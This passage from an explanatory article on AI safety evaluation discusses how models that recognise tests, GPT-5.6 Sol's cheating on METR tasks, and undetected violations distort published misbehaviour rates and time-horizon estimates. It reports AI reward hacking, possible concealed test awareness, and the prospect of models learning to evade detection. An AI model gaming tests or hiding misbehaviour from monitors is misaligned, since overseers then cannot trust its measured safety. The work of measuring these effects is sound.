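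Suppose Mythos 5.2 also recognised 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those. All its violations would then fall in the other 57 percent, where the rate would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4 percent. That is still far below 39 percent. But the model may have recognised mainly the most tempting scenarios. In that case, its rate could be much higher if it recognised none of them, and the published numbers are not enough to rule this out.

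A model's remarks about being tested are even harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) reports that the safety group Apollo Research found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them without saying so.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated runs that involved the cheating mentioned in Transformer's headline. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software.

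| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting a cheat as a failure is right only if the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work nobody wanted. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

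A rate of violations per hour of human work also depends on whether the evaluator counts tasks on which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that would each take a human four hours. It completes 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. If only honest work counts, the rate is 20 violations in 240 hours, or 8.3 per 100 hours. If the cheated tasks also count, the total rises to 320 hours and the rate falls to 6.3 per 100 hours, so crediting them makes the agent look safer.

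METR adds that the prompts in its software and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories that use different prompts or task wording may therefore get different cheating rates for the same model.

These counts include only the violations that someone detected. If one model cheats in 10 percent of runs and the evaluator catches 90 percent of them, the published rate is 9 percent. If another cheats in 15 percent of runs but the evaluator catches only half, the published rate is 7.5 percent, and the worse model looks better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators can estimate the share they miss by planting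 known violations among the records and counting how many their monitors find, although a planted violation may be easier to spot than one a model has tried to hide.
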